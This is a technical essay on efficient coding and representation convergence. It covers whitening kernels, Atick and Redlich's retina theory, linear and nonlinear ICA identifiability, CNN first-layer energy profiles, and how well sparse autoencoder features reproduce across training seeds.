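An input is a column of numbers x, such as the brightness of each pixel, with the average input subtracted so that the mean is zero. Its covariance matrix Σ has the variance of each number on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere. We assume that no number is an exact weighted sum of the others, so Σ has an inverse. A linear code z = Wx has covariance WΣWᵀ, and whitening means choosing weights W so that this covariance is the identity matrix I.

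To find all the solutions, define Q = WΣ^(1/2), where Σ^(1/2) is the symmetric square root of Σ. Then

QQᵀ = WΣ^(1/2)Σ^(1/2)Wᵀ = WΣWᵀ = I

so Q is a rotation, possibly with a reflection, and

W = QΣ^(−1/2)

Any rotation Q will do, which is why Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, count infinitely many whitening matrices. But the choice makes no difference to the kernel. For any two inputs x and y,

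(Wx)ᵀ(Wy) = xᵀΣ^(−1/2)QᵀQΣ^(−1/2)y = xᵀΣ⁻¹y

The right-hand side contains only the inputs and their covariance.

Take two sensors that each have variance 1 and have a correlation of 0.8, so Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]. Here are two of the many ways to whiten them, applied to the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1):

| Whitened code | Units | Code for (1, 1) | Code for (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 0.75(2x₁ − x₂) and 0.75(2x₂ − x₁) | (0.75, 0.75) | (2.24, −2.24) |
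| Principal components | 0.53(x₁ + x₂) and 1.58(x₁ − x₂) | (1.05, 0) | (0, 3.16) |

In the symmetric code, each unit doubles one sensor's reading and subtracts the other's, while in the principal-components code, one unit adds the two readings and the other takes their difference. Despite these different units, the responses to the two inputs have an inner product of 0 and lengths of 1.05 and 3.16 in both codes.

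Kessy and colleagues show that each of these codes is best for some purpose. The symmetric code changes the input as little as possible, and the principal-components code captures as much of the original variation as possible in the first few units. The choice between them affects the individual units but not the kernel.

The example also shows a drawback of whitening. The input (1, −1) is unusual, because the sensors normally agree, and its code is three times as long as the code for (1, 1). Whitening gives equal weight to every direction, including those in which the input varies little, even if that variation is mostly noise.

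### When a second modality is a linear image of the first

Suppose that a second system never receives x. Whenever the first system receives x, the second receives Mx, where M is an invertible matrix. Its inputs have covariance MΣMᵀ, so its whitened kernel is

(Mx)ᵀ(MΣMᵀ)⁻¹(My) = xᵀMᵀ(Mᵀ)⁻¹Σ⁻¹M⁻¹My = xᵀΣ⁻¹y

This is the first system's kernel, and M has disappeared.

If the second modality multiplies the first sensor's reading by 3 and the second's by 0.5, the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) become (3, 0.5) and (3, −0.5). The two inputs are perpendicular in the first modality (cosine 0) but point in nearly the same direction in the second (cosine 8.75/9.25, or about 0.95). After whitening, the cosine is 0 in both. For this case, the efficient-coding argument is a theorem, and the two systems arrive at the same kernel despite having different sensors and no contact with each other.

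Conversely, if two whitened codes have the same kernel, some rotation turns one into the other, and undoing both whitenings gives a linear map between the original inputs. Whitening therefore strengthens a match from "the same up to an invertible linear map" to "the same up to a rotation", but it cannot produce a match between inputs that no linear map connects, such as the pixels of a photograph and the words of its caption. Nonlinear codes might match such inputs, but independence constrains them far less than it constrains linear codes.

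A match between whitened kernels can also be trivial. Suppose we whiten n inputs using their own covariance, and the code has at least n − 1 independent directions. Every input then has a similarity of n − 1 with itself and −1 with every other input, whatever the network computes. Kornblith and colleagues found a version of this problem with scores that don't change under invertible linear maps. Agreement between whitened codes is evidence only if there are many more inputs than directions.

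### How limited capacity breaks the match

Efficient coding is a theory about limited capacity, but the result above assumes no noise and as many output units as inputs. If either assumption is relaxed, the representations may no longer match.

Suppose each system in the example can have only one unit. Each keeps the direction in which its input varies most, which is the best linear summary in one number, and scales it to a variance of 1. For the first system, this direction is the sum of the sensors and accounts for 90 per cent of the variance. For the second system, whose covariance is [[9, 1.2], [1.2, 0.25]], it is almost exactly the first sensor and accounts for 99 per cent.

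| | Code for the first input | Code for the second input | Inner product |
|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 1.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Second system | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The second system barely distinguishes the two inputs, while the first separates them completely. Each system's selection is correct for its own sensors, but variance depends on the scale of measurement, so tripling one sensor's scale makes selection by variance favor whatever that sensor measures. The two systems would still match if M only rotated the input or scaled it uniformly, or if something other than variance led both to keep the same information about the world.

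Noise has a similar effect even when no dimension is lost. If every sensor in both modalities adds independent noise of variance ν, whitening the noisy inputs gives the kernels

xᵀ(Σ + νI)⁻¹y and xᵀ(Σ + ν(MᵀM)⁻¹)⁻¹y

With ν = 0.2, the cosine between the two inputs is still 0 in the first system but 0.33 in the second. The second modality halves one sensor's signal without halving its noise, so the second system's best code relies less on that sensor. The kernels would agree if M transformed the noise along with the signal, but separate sensors usually have their own noise.

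### What selects the retina's filters

A brain or a network has particular units, so something has to select one of the infinitely many rotations that whitening allows. For the eye, the physicists Joseph Atick and Norman Redlich proposed that noise and the layout of the retina largely determine which one.

Their theory concerns ganglion cells, whose fibres carry the retina's output to the brain. Many of these cells respond with roughly a weighted sum of the light falling on a small patch of the retina, the cell's receptive field. Atick (1992), in *Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?*, assumes that every cell applies the same weights around its own position, which lets the theory treat each spatial frequency, or fineness of stripe, separately. In natural scenes the strength of a frequency f falls roughly as 1/f, so a whitening filter's sensitivity must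 rise in proportion to f. In bright light, measured sensitivities do rise this way at low frequencies, and multiplying them by 1/f gives a nearly flat output.

The measured curves turn down at higher frequencies. Random variation in the arrival of light is about equally strong at all frequencies, but the signal is weakest in fine detail. A filter that whitened everything would therefore mostly amplify noise there. Atick's model smooths the image before whitening it, which makes the filter most sensitive to intermediate frequencies. In dim light, noise matters more, so the filter should favour coarse patterns. Recordings from cats and macaques show this shift. Atick and Redlich (1992), in *What Does the Retina Know About Natural Scenes?*, derive a family of sensitivity curves for different light levels and compare them with measurements of human vision.

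Decorrelation determines how strongly the filter passes each frequency, but not the phase, which is the position of each wave's stripes. Requiring the filter to be local lines up all the waves at the cell's own position. This gives a compact, symmetric filter, with a centre that excites the cell and a surround that inhibits it, or the reverse. The symmetric code for two sensors is a tiny version of this. The filter's size depends on noise. Without noise, the centre would be only one pixel wide, as Bell and Sejnowski (1997) point out in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*.

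Real retinas whiten only partially. In *Do retinal ganglion cells project natural scenes to their principal subspace*, Abbasi-Asl, Pehlevan and colleagues (2016) recorded 152 salamander ganglion cells during natural movies and found that the cells' firing rates were less correlated than the scenes but still significantly correlated. The noiseless theorem is therefore at best an approximation for a real eye, though the result doesn't refute Atick and Redlich, whose theory predicts incomplete whitening.

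The theory also predicts differences between systems. In the most common colour-sensitive ganglion cells of primates, one type of colour receptor excites the centre and another inhibits the surround, for example red against green. In goldfish, a cell can compare red with green at every point of its receptive field, with opposite signs in the centre and the surround. Atick attributes such differences to the animals' visual environments. If that is correct, efficient coding explains both the similarities and the differences between species' visual systems.

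### Independence selects the units

Another way to choose a rotation is to require independent units. *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000) illustrates this with two people talking in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a different weighted sum of the voices, so the recordings are x = As, where s holds the voices and A the weights. Independent component analysis, or ICA, looks for a matrix W that makes the units of u = Wx independent, and so separates the voices even though A is unknown.

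ICA cannot recover the scale, sign or order of the voices, because doubling a voice and halving its weights leaves the recordings unchanged, as does flipping both signs or listing the voices in another order. Researchers usually fix the scale by giving every unit a variance of 1. Independent units are also uncorrelated, so the resulting code is whitened, and ICA only determines Q.

Whitening alone guarantees that the two networks' kernels agree, so independence adds nothing there. Independence matters for a stricter kind of match, in which the networks have the same individual units up to order and sign. Kapoor and colleagues found partial agreement of this kind between image classifiers.

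Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, presents ICA as an extension of principal component analysis, which removes only the correlations between units. Comon also proved the uniqueness theorem behind ICA. Under mild assumptions, the only linear maps that turn one set of independent variables into another are those that reorder and rescale them (Theis, 2015, *Uniqueness of real and complex linear independent component analysis revisited*). The main assumption concerns Gaussian sources, which follow the bell curve. When there are no more sources than observations, ICA determines the mixture if and only if at most one source is Gaussian (Wang and Seigal, 2024, *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*).

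The proof uses the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. If two weighted sums of independent variables are independent of each other, every variable with a non-zero weight in both must be Gaussian. Let s be a vector of n sources and B an invertible matrix for which the units of u = Bs are independent.

1. Each non-Gaussian source can appear in only one unit, by the Darmois–Skitovich theorem.
2. Two such sources cannot appear in the same unit, because their columns in B would then be multiples of each other and B would not be invertible.
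3. If one source is Gaussian, the others occupy n − 1 different units, and the remaining unit must contain only the Gaussian source.
4. The Gaussian source cannot appear anywhere else, because two units that contained it would be correlated.

Every unit therefore contains exactly one source.

With two Gaussian sources this fails. If both have a variance of 1, their joint density is

p(s₁, s₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2)

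The joint density of two independent Gaussian variables with equal variance depends only on the distance from the centre, so the cloud of points is round. Rotating it gives two new variables that are just as independent, so the data can't show which pair was the original. Two independent sources that are uniform over the same interval, centred on zero, form a square instead. Rotating the square by 45 degrees turns it into a diamond, where a point at the far left or right corner must have a height of zero. The rotated coordinates are no longer independent, because one now gives information about the other.

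If a second modality receives Mx, its input is MAs, another mixture of the same sources. Under the theorem's conditions, both systems find the same units up to order and sign, however different their sensors are. Among results for linear codes, this one supports the efficient-coding argument most strongly.

The theorem applies only if the input is a linear mixture of independent sources, and natural images are not such mixtures. For example, objects in them hide one another instead of adding together. Olshausen (2001), in *Visual Systems*, notes that a simple linear model cannot in general reach complete independence. An algorithm can then only make the units as independent as possible, and the theorem does not guarantee that this solution is unique or that different measures of dependence lead to the same one.

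### Edge-like filters from natural images

ICA still gives an informative result on natural images. Correlations alone cannot reveal edges, because an edge is where waves of many frequencies line up, and correlations depend only on the strength of each frequency, not its phase. Olshausen and Field (1996) show in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* that images with scrambled phases, which contain no recognisable lines or edges, have principal components that look identical to those of real scenes.

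Bell and Sejnowski used a method called infomax, which passes each output through an S-shaped function g and then maximises the joint entropy of the results. For outputs yᵢ = g(uᵢ),

H(y₁, …, yₙ) = Σ H(yᵢ) − I(y₁, …, yₙ)

where I is the information that the outputs share. If g has the same shape as a source's cumulative distribution, an output carrying that source is spread evenly over its range and has the highest possible entropy. The joint entropy is then greatest when nothing is shared, so maximising it makes the outputs independent. In practice nobody knows the right g in advance. Bell and Sejnowski used a standard S-curve, which suits sources that are usually near zero and occasionally large.

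Bell and Sejnowski trained 144 ICA filters on 17,595 patches of 12 by 12 pixels, taken from four pictures of trees, leaves and similar scenes. Most of the filters responded to an edge at a particular place and angle, much as simple cells do in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process images. Among the other whitened codes, principal components gave wave patterns that covered the whole patch, and symmetric whitening gave single-pixel centres with surrounds. The codes also differed in excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a Gaussian variable and high for one that is usually near zero but occasionally takes large values. It averaged 10.0 for the ICA filters, 4.5 for symmetric whitening and 3.7 for principal components.

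Olshausen and Field had already obtained similar filters without requiring independence. They described each patch I as a weighted sum of learned patterns φᵢ with activities aᵢ, and minimised

Σ (I − Σ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σ S(aᵢ/σ)

where the constant σ sets the scale of the activities. The first term penalises lost information, and the second penalises descriptions that spread activity over many patterns, with λ setting the balance. Training 192 patterns on patches from ten landscapes of the American northwest produced patterns that were local, oriented and tuned to different scales. The entropy of each activity fell from 4.6 to 4.0 bits, while the error in the reconstructed patches was 10 per cent of the images' variance. Three different forms of S gave similar results.

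Olshausen and Field trained the same algorithm on artificial images. It learned single pixels from images made of a few scattered pixels, and gratings from images made of a few gratings. The edges it learns from natural scenes therefore come from the statistics of those scenes rather than a preference built into the algorithm. This supports the efficient-coding argument, which requires the input to determine the code.

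The agreement is only approximate, though. Bell and Sejnowski restarted their algorithm from several random sets of weights and reported "qualitatively similar" results, not filters that matched one by one. Most of their filters picked up fine detail, while Olshausen and Field's covered a range of scales. Part of this difference came from how the images were prepared, because infomax also produced patterns at several scales when Bell and Sejnowski ran it on Olshausen's filtered images. Two systems trained on similar scenes under similar principles can therefore learn noticeably different filters if their images are preprocessed differently.

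### The first layers of trained vision networks

Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image, provide the best evidence for efficient coding in artificial networks. Their first layer computes weighted sums of pixels before any nonlinear step, so the linear theory applies to it directly. *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (2025) compares first-layer filters from networks trained to name objects with the edge filters of ICA, and the two look similar. Huh and colleagues cite evidence that early layers are more interchangeable between networks than later ones, and link this to the edge-like filters found in both artificial and biological vision.

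Similar-looking filters do not guarantee similar kernels, because a kernel depends on how active each filter is as well as on its shape. *Convergent Learning* (2015) compared four networks whose first layers all contained edge filters and blobs of colour. Within a network, the average activity of the most and least active filters differed by a factor of ten to a hundred or more, but the most active filters differed from network to network.

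Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, made a more exact comparison that ignores rotations. They took the principal directions uᵢ of small image patches and measured how sensitive a layer's K filters wₖ are to each one:

eᵢ² = (1/K) Σ (wₖᵀuᵢ)²

These sensitivities form the layer's energy profile, which peaked at intermediate frequencies, as the retina's filters do in bright light. On three collections of pictures, profiles from different random starting points correlated at 0.97 to 0.99. Profiles from two architectures, VGG and ResNet, correlated at 0.80 to 0.92, while the correlations between trained and untrained filters were near zero. The first layer also removed much of the redundancy between neighbouring positions. At a distance of ten pixels, the correlation was above 0.5 for raw pictures and random filters, but about 0.2 for learned filters.

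An energy profile describes only part of a kernel, because it leaves out how the filters combine different principal directions. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) provides some of this missing information. In a small network, the main directions of the filters stayed close to those of the image patches throughout training, with real or random labels. If the alignment were perfect, the energy profile would determine the first layer's kernel up to scale, and a fully whitened profile would again give xᵀΣ⁻¹y. So the first layers of trained networks are approximately what the linear theory predicts, even though their training, unlike some newer methods, does not reward whitening.

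### Whether efficiency is the cause

Chowers and Weiss tested whether networks learn this profile because it is useful for the task. They fixed the first layer at random filters, which are about equally sensitive to all frequencies, and trained only the later layers. Deep networks performed almost as well as when the first layer was trained too. They also trained networks on random labels, for which no set of filters should be especially useful, and the profiles still had correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 with those learned from true labels. So the profile's usefulness for the task does not explain why networks learn it.

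They explain it instead by how gradient descent, the standard training method, changes the weights step by step. In a simple linear network whose labels are unrelated to any single principal direction, the profile after t steps is proportional to

(1 − (1 − ηλᵢ²)ᵗ) / λᵢ

Here λᵢ² is the strength of direction i in the patches and η is the step size. A finite set of pictures always contains accidental correlations between patches and labels. Gradient descent fits these correlations, which are larger in stronger directions. Early in training, the profile is roughly proportional to λᵢ, so strong directions dominate. After unlimited training, it approaches 1/λᵢ, which is whitening. In between, the network has whitened only the strong directions, and its sensitivity peaks at directions of intermediate strength. The retina's curve has a similar shape, but that shape comes from noise, whereas the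 network's comes from stopping after a finite number of steps. With the best-fitting t, the formula's correlation with the profiles of real networks was between 0.90 and 0.96.

This account explains the energy profile but not why the filters look like edges, because rotating the filters leaves the profile unchanged. There are several possible causes of the edges:

- *Ordinary learning from non-Gaussian inputs.* *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* (2025) derives local filters from the training of a network on image-like data, without any efficiency constraint.
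- *Many other learning rules.* Brito and Gerstner (2016), in *Nonlinear Hebbian learning as a unifying principle in receptive field formation*, show that a family of rules, in which a connection changes with its input and a nonlinear function of the cell's response, gives similar filters on natural images. The shapes depended strongly on the images and their preparation and only modestly on the rule, and local filters did not require sparse activity.
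- *Invariance.* A system that has to recognise things after they move or change size may need such filters for that reason. *Unsupervised Learning of Invariant Representations in Hierarchical Architectures* (2013) derives Gabor functions, which are small patches of stripes that fade at the edges, as the best templates for tolerating shifts and changes of scale. *Harmonics of Learning* (2023) proves that wave-like features must appear in a broad class of networks that ignore a symmetry of their input.

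A convolutional network's architecture also imposes the locality and uniformity that Atick and Redlich had to assume for the retina, because it applies the same small filters at every position.

Most of these explanations share the first premise of the efficient-coding argument, that the systems receive inputs with similar statistics. They differ on whether efficiency helps explain what the systems learn, and edge-like filters cannot settle this because all of the explanations predict them. An experiment by Chowers and Weiss does distinguish between the explanations for the energy profile. They kept the same pictures but sorted them into new classes by how strongly each varied along one principal direction. If the first layer were simply an efficient code for the pictures, its profile should have stayed the same. But the profile changed, as it should if it depends on how gradient descent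 fits labels. Its correlation with the profile learned from random labels fell to about zero. In ordinary training, then, the first layer approximates an efficient code because the labels happen to be almost uncorrelated with the individual principal directions of the patches.

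## Why nonlinear networks can reduce redundancy in many different ways

A linear code can only stretch, shear, rotate and flip its input, so whitening leaves everything but a rotation fixed. Neural networks can also bend their inputs, so two codes can both be lossless, have independent units and use every unit's range evenly, yet differ in which inputs they represent as similar. The third premise of the efficient-coding argument, that the best code is unique up to harmless changes, is therefore false unless something other than efficiency narrows the choice.

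### Independent units from any input

*Nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1999) proved that if a code can use any function, its units can always be made independent in infinitely many ways. The basic construction goes back to Georges Darmois in 1952 (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023, *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*).

It amounts to ranking. Suppose the inputs are people's heights and weights, which are correlated. Replace each height with its percentile in the population, and each weight with its percentile among people of that height. The first number is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The second is also spread evenly, whatever the height, so neither number helps anyone guess the other. For inputs x₁, …, xₙ with a continuous distribution, the units are

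zᵢ = P(Xᵢ ≤ xᵢ | X₁ = x₁, …, Xᵢ₋₁ = xᵢ₋₁)

The code replaces each variable with the value of its distribution function conditional on the earlier variables. This loses no information, because we can recover x₁ from z₁, then x₂ from z₂ and x₁, and so on.

But the order of the variables is arbitrary. Starting with weight gives a different code (weight, then height among people of that weight) that is also lossless and just as free of redundancy.

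A case with simple formulas shows how much the order matters. Let two sensors have readings between 0 and 1, with the second never above the first and all such pairs equally likely. Starting from the first sensor, the construction gives the units x₁² and x₂/x₁. Starting from the second, it gives 1 − (1 − x₂)² and (x₁ − x₂)/(1 − x₂). Here are three inputs in both codes:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Code starting from x₁ | Code starting from x₂ |
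|---|---|---|
| P = (0.2, 0.1) | (0.04, 0.50) | (0.19, 0.11) |
| Q = (0.9, 0.1) | (0.81, 0.11) | (0.19, 0.89) |
| R = (0.9, 0.8) | (0.81, 0.89) | (0.96, 0.50) |

In the raw readings, Q is equally far from P and R. In the first code, Q is nearer to R (at a distance of 0.78, compared with 0.86 from P), and in the second it is nearer to P by the same margin. Whitening is no basis for choosing between the codes, because the units in both are already uncorrelated and have the same variance. The joint entropy that Bell and Sejnowski maximised is no basis either, because both codes reach its highest possible value.

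Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that, besides reordering the inputs, we can transform them in any way we like before applying the construction, so almost any function of the input can serve as one of the independent units. For example, one unit could be the brightness of a photograph's top left pixel. We can then give each unit any distribution we want, including that of the true underlying sources, without recovering those sources. Non-Gaussian sources, which made the linear problem solvable, therefore don't make the nonlinear problem solvable.

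### Twisting a round cloud

A second example starts with an ideal code and distorts its geometry. The code has two independent units, each with a standard Gaussian distribution. The distortion rotates each point about the origin by the angle π(r − 1), where r is the point's distance from the origin.

Each circle turns onto itself by an angle that depends on its radius r. The density of this Gaussian cloud depends only on r, so the distribution is unchanged and the new units are again independent standard Gaussians. No information is lost, because r stays the same and determines how far to turn each point back. The point (1, 0) stays where it is, while (2, 0) makes a half turn and lands on (−2, 0). The distance between the two points goes from 1 to 3, and their inner product goes from 2 to −2. No linear map can do this, rotations included, because a linear map that keeps (1, 0) in place must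 also keep (2, 0) in place.

Over a large sample, the CKA between the original code and the twisted one is about 0.01, so by that measure two perfectly efficient codes for the same input are almost unrelated.

The twist disrupts very close neighbours less. Two points on the same circle stay exactly the same distance apart. Two points on the same ray, a tiny distance δ apart, end up δ√(1 + π²r²) apart, which is 3.3δ at r = 1. The twist turns a small round neighbourhood into a narrow ellipse of the same area, so some of a point's nearest neighbours stay nearest and others are replaced. In a dense sample, an input keeps on average about 36 per cent of its close neighbours. This fits the conjecture by Shi and colleagues that a smooth change of code leaves the neighbour score between 0 and 1.

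However fine the scale at which we compare two codes, a fast enough twist can make them disagree at that scale. With the angle 100π(r − 1), the points (1, 0) and (1.01, 0) end up on opposite sides of the origin, 2.01 apart, and an input keeps only about half a per cent of its close neighbours even in an extremely dense sample. Twists can also scramble the detail while keeping the broad layout. If the units are uniform rather than Gaussian, we can do this by twisting the points inside many small discs and leaving everything else alone. Koepke and colleagues describe roughly this pattern in vision and language networks, but independence does not predict it over any other.

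Adding noise to the units would not distinguish between the codes. If the noise is added after the code and is independent of it, the transmitted information is the entropy of the noisy units minus the entropy of the noise. For a given noise distribution, this depends only on the distribution of the units, which the twist leaves unchanged.

Twisted codes can be just as efficient as untwisted ones, but this doesn't show that real networks learn them. If separately trained networks agree, something besides efficiency, such as the architecture, the training procedure or the task, must influence which efficient code they learn.

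The same gap appears when researchers try to align real networks without knowing which inputs correspond. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard et al., 2026) trained a coupled pair of feature extractors on two networks' representations and required their outputs to have the same distribution. On real data, this did not match individual inputs correctly. Giving the method the correct pairs for as little as 1 per cent of the data fixed this. A twisted code has the same distribution as an untwisted one, so matching distributions cannot distinguish them, but a single known pair can.

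### Agreement between runs and recovery of the true causes

*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties a training method might have, which research on this problem often conflates. A method is statistically identifiable if every run that reaches the optimum gives the same representation, up to some simple transformation such as a rotation. It is structurally identifiable if every run recovers the factors that produced the data, such as an object's position and colour.

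Networks that recover the true factors will agree with each other, but networks can also agree without recovering them. For example, if two networks both applied Darmois's construction starting from the same pixel, their representations would match perfectly, yet neither would have learned anything about the objects in the picture. For the efficient-coding argument, it is enough that networks agree. Under the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the representation they agree on is also a model of reality.

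The best-known experiment on the subject tested whether networks recover the true factors of variation behind unlabelled images. Around 2018, many researchers hoped to learn "disentangled" representations, in which each unit follows one of these factors. They usually used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an input into a few noisy numbers and then reconstructs it, and added a penalty for dependence between those numbers. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved a version of the impossibility result, then trained more than 12,000 models, covering six such methods, on seven image datasets whose true factors were known.

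The random seed and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good runs without using the true factors. *Nonlinear independent component analysis for principled disentanglement in unsupervised deep learning* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Morioka, 2023) connects this to theory. A standard variational autoencoder assumes independent Gaussian units of equal variance. This distribution is the same in every direction, so even rotating the units leaves the fit to the data unchanged.

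This is strong evidence that independence alone isn't enough to recover the factors, but weaker evidence about whether kernels agree. A rotation can mix the factors across units, which severely lowers a disentanglement score but doesn't change the kernel. Two training runs could therefore both score badly on disentanglement even if the similarity between any two pictures is the same in both.

In later work, Nelson and colleagues trained ordinary autoencoders, with no penalty for dependence, and then applied linear independent component analysis to the learned representations. This raised the score for how closely each unit follows a single factor from 0.39 to 0.65, averaged over four collections of pictures. Two specialised methods, of the kind Locatello and colleagues had tested, scored 0.59 and 0.58. The researchers used the true factors to help choose the settings for all of these models,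 so the scores are best cases. On photographs of a real robot arm, all three specialised methods in the comparison still scored higher than the autoencoder with the linear step. A linear step can only help this much if the autoencoder has already laid out the factors in a nearly linear way, so in these experiments, at least, training introduced little of the nonlinear distortion that the networks allow.

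### Time, labels and second views

Additional constraints can rule out codes that mix the sources but still have independent outputs. In *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016) divided recordings whose statistics change over time into segments, then trained a network to identify which segment each time point came from. This method recovers the sources if they are independent within every segment and their distributions differ enough between segments.

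The twist shows why, because it keeps the two coordinates independent only when the cloud is round. If the first source varies twice as much as the second in some segment, the cloud there is an ellipse, and twisting turns it into a spiral whose coordinates depend on each other. The twisted code therefore fails, because a code now has to produce independent units in every segment.

Hyvärinen and colleagues sketch the proof, which is short. Suppose that in segment τ the log-density of source sᵢ is bᵢ(sᵢ) + λᵢ(τ)qᵢ(sᵢ), up to a constant, so that only the number λᵢ changes between segments.

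1. The log-density of the observed data is the sum of these terms plus a term for how much the mixing stretches volume. The volume term is the same in every segment.
2. Subtracting one segment's log-density from another's removes the volume term and every bᵢ. What is left is a weighted sum of the qᵢ(sᵢ).
3. A rival code that fits every segment must produce the same differences. With more segments than sources, and enough variety among them, its own functions q must be a linear mixture of the true ones.
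4. Ordinary linear independent component analysis undoes a linear mixture.

This recovers each source up to a function of that source alone. In the simplest models, where only the variance changes, it recovers only the squares of the sources. Two codes can therefore recover the same sources in this sense and still have different kernels. When the sources instead have steady statistics but depend on their own past, the function must be monotonic (always increasing or always decreasing). Redundancy reduction then fixes the function, apart from a flip, by requiring each unit to use its range evenly. In this case, time structure and efficiency determine the kernel together, but neither is enough alone.

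*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) shows that any observed variable that shifts the sources' distributions can replace the segment number. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) extended the idea to variational autoencoders and traced the earlier failures to models whose assumed distribution for the units does not depend on any such variable. A second view of the same thing can also replace the segment number. Pictures and their captions might serve as the two views, but the method needs both together, and a vision network trained only on pictures has no captions to use.

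Labels play a similar role in ordinary training. Image classifiers and next-word predictors turn an input x into a representation η(x), and give each possible answer y a score η(x)·t(y), where t(y) is a vector learned for that answer. If two trained models assign the same probabilities, the difference between any two answers' scores must be the same in both models, as in the subtraction argument for segments. With enough different answers, the two models' representations can then differ only by an invertible linear map, a result that Nelson and colleagues credit to Roeder and colleagues (2021).

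The result covers only the last representation before the output, and it assumes perfect training on unlimited data. It also guarantees a match only up to a linear map, which can change the kernel. Whitening would remove that remaining freedom, so efficient coding could make the kernels match too. But most of the similarity comes from the shared task, and the result gives no guarantee for two networks trained on different tasks, such as naming objects and predicting words.

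### Limits on stretching

A second remedy restricts the code instead of the data. Near r = 1, the slow twist stretches some distances by a factor of 3.4 and shrinks others by the same factor, and the distortion grows with r. If the map from one code to the other may stretch or shrink local distances by at most 10 per cent, then at r = 2 it can twist by no more than 5 or 6 degrees per unit of r, compared with 180 degrees for the slow twist.

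Hyvärinen and colleagues use a classical theorem by Liouville to show that a smooth map that preserves all local distances between spaces of the same dimension can only be a rotation or reflection plus a shift. Requiring networks to preserve these distances would give the efficient-coding argument the kernel match it needs, but it would also rule out every nonlinear code. Theorists therefore look for less strict constraints, such as requiring maps to be conformal. Conformal maps preserve angles but may change scale from place to place, as a Mercator map does. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved that in two dimensions, with some further assumptions, requiring the mixing to be conformal makes the solution unique up to a rotation. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) proves that conformal mixing can be undone more generally. In three or more dimensions,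 however, very few maps are conformal.

Nelson and colleagues settle for approximate uniqueness. They split a network into an early part, which produces the representation, and a later part, which turns it into the output. Suppose the output is the same in every run, and the later part changes local distances by a factor of at most 1 + L in either direction. The representations then match up to a rigid movement, with an error of at most

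ε = c√(2L + L²)Δ

where c and Δ do not depend on L. With no stretching the match is exact, and it loosens as L grows.

To test this, they trained pairs of small autoencoders on handwritten digits and limited how much the decoder could distort distances. Each of the decoder's three layers rotates its input and then multiplies negative values by a number a between 0 and 1, so the decoder can distort distances by a factor of at most 1/a³. The decoder is linear at a = 1, and the limit is 8 at a = 0.5. As the theory predicts, the representations matched better after the best rigid movement when the decoders distorted distances less.

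For large trained networks, the match is looser. Nelson and colleagues compared pairs of networks that differed only in their training run, and measured the average error as a fraction of the largest distance between two inputs in the representation. For the language model Pythia-160M, the error was 0.15 after the best rigid movement with rescaling and 0.13 after the best linear map. For the image classifier ResNet-18, it was 0.21 and 0.18. These errors are not small, because most pairs of inputs are much closer together than the farthest pair. Still, a rigid movement did nearly as well as a linear map, as Kapoor and colleagues and Murphy and Brostow also found.

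Efficient coding somewhat disfavors stretching if noise enters both before and after the code. A code that stretches the input in one direction amplifies the earlier noise in that direction. In the direction it shrinks, the later noise obscures more of the signal. When the noise is small and equal in both places, the code with the slow twist carries about one bit less information about the input than the untwisted code. So the theory favors the untwisted code once it includes both sources of noise, which also brings it closer to Atick and Redlich's account of the retina.

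However, limits on stretching weaken the case for the cross-modal claim, because they tie a code to the distances between the inputs it has to reproduce. Two autoencoders trained on photographs are both tied to distances between photographs, so we have reason to expect similar codes. An autoencoder trained on captions is tied to distances between captions instead, and very different photographs can have nearly the same caption. The assumption that best explains similarity within a modality therefore predicts that codes will differ between modalities wherever the distances differ.

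### Sparse codes from different seeds

Olshausen and Field obtained edge-like patterns by requiring sparsity, meaning that only a few units are active at a time. Sparsity alone does not make a nonlinear code unique, because Darmois's construction can give the units any distribution, including one whose values are nearly always close to zero. Sparsity does help narrow the possible codes when there is also a restriction on how the units combine. For example, some proofs limit how many observed variables each source may influence, and sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to break a network's activity into interpretable features, require the reconstruction to be linear.

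A sparse autoencoder takes a vector of activity from one layer of a network and reconstructs it as a weighted sum of learned directions, one per feature. It has many more features than the layer has units, but only a few can be active for any input. Training two sparse autoencoders on the same layer and data, from different random starting weights, tests whether information preservation and sparsity determine a code, because differences in input can't explain any differences between the codes they learn.

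Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the features of two such runs as closely as possible. They counted a feature as shared if its reading and writing directions each had a cosine of at least 0.7 with those of its partner. By this measure, 42 per cent of about 33,000 features were shared on Pythia-160M, and 30 per cent of 131,000 on Llama 3 8B. When they trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features had clear interpretations, so a feature can be interpretable without appearing in other runs.

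In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs, a more favourable result than Paulo and Belrose's. The two results are compatible because Gerasimov and colleagues used a different model and a smaller dictionary, and compared only the writing directions. Paulo and Belrose also found that smaller dictionaries overlap more.

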